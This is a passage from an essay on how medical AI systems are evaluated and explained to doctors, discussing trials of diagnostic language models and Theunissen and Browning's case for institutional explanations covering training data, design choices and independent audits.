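Randomised trials of language models have mostly used written cases, including Everett and colleagues' trial, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses. In 2026 Andrew Bean and his colleagues published a trial in which they gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify a relevant condition and decide where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

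When the researchers gave the models the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The people often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. A company that tested only the model would have missed this problem. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

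Evidence from real patients is scarcer. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without an AI system that checked their notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the system. But the physicians judged written records, and the study found no clear difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. OpenAI also made the underlying model, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

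### Institutional explanations

A doctor can make little use of a good trial she knows nothing about. Theunissen and Browning describe a woman who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when an AI system predicted that another round would make her cancer less likely to return. Her doctors pressed her to accept, but they couldn't tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, what it had based the prediction on or when anyone had last evaluated it.

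Theunissen and Browning think doctors in this position need an institutional explanation. It would cover the training data and the system's limits, as well as who designed the system and for what purpose, how clinicians took part, how well it worked in real clinics and when someone will next audit it. They borrow a comparison with surgery from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Patients agree to surgery because they trust the training, licensing and supervision behind the surgeon, not because the consent form explains it fully. Theunissen and Browning argue that an accuracy figure is likewise convincing only to someone with grounds to trust the people who produced it.

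An institutional explanation should also cover the value judgements in a system's design. A developer who sets a low threshold for flagging cancer has decided to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases. The woman with cancer might have weighed another round of chemotherapy differently from her doctors, and she could have discussed this better if they had known what the system was designed to achieve.

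The explanation must also stay current. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic model to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because doctors had little other information. Eight months later, doctors knew far more, and both the virus and the people catching it had changed. Theunissen and Browning argue that by then hospitals could no longer justify relying on the model without an independent test.

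Much of this resembles a drug label, and it overlaps with what the FDA recommends for exempt software. If the company is the only source, it has the same weakness as that exemption. Epic reported much better figures for its first sepsis model than the Michigan researchers found, so even a clear and complete explanation from Epic would have misled a doctor. Drug companies write their own labels too, but the FDA reviews the trials behind them.

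Critics can also object that an institutional explanation doesn't help with a single doubtful case, because it would be the same for every patient the model flags. Ruth's radiologist wants to know whether the model reacted to the old tuberculosis scar on Ruth's lung, and she can't learn that from a description of the training data. Test results showing that the model often raises false alarms on scarred lungs would help, but the developers would have them only if they had foreseen the problem. Theunissen and Browning think explanations of individual outputs can be useful, but only once a doctor has good reason to trust the system.

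A drug label has a similar limit, since Ruth's psychiatrist can't learn from it whether lithium will work for her. But the psychiatrist can measure the lithium in Ruth's blood, watch her mood over the following months and stop the drug if it fails. The radiologist can't try out a diagnosis this way. If there is no second test, an institutional explanation gives the radiologist only the model's average record.
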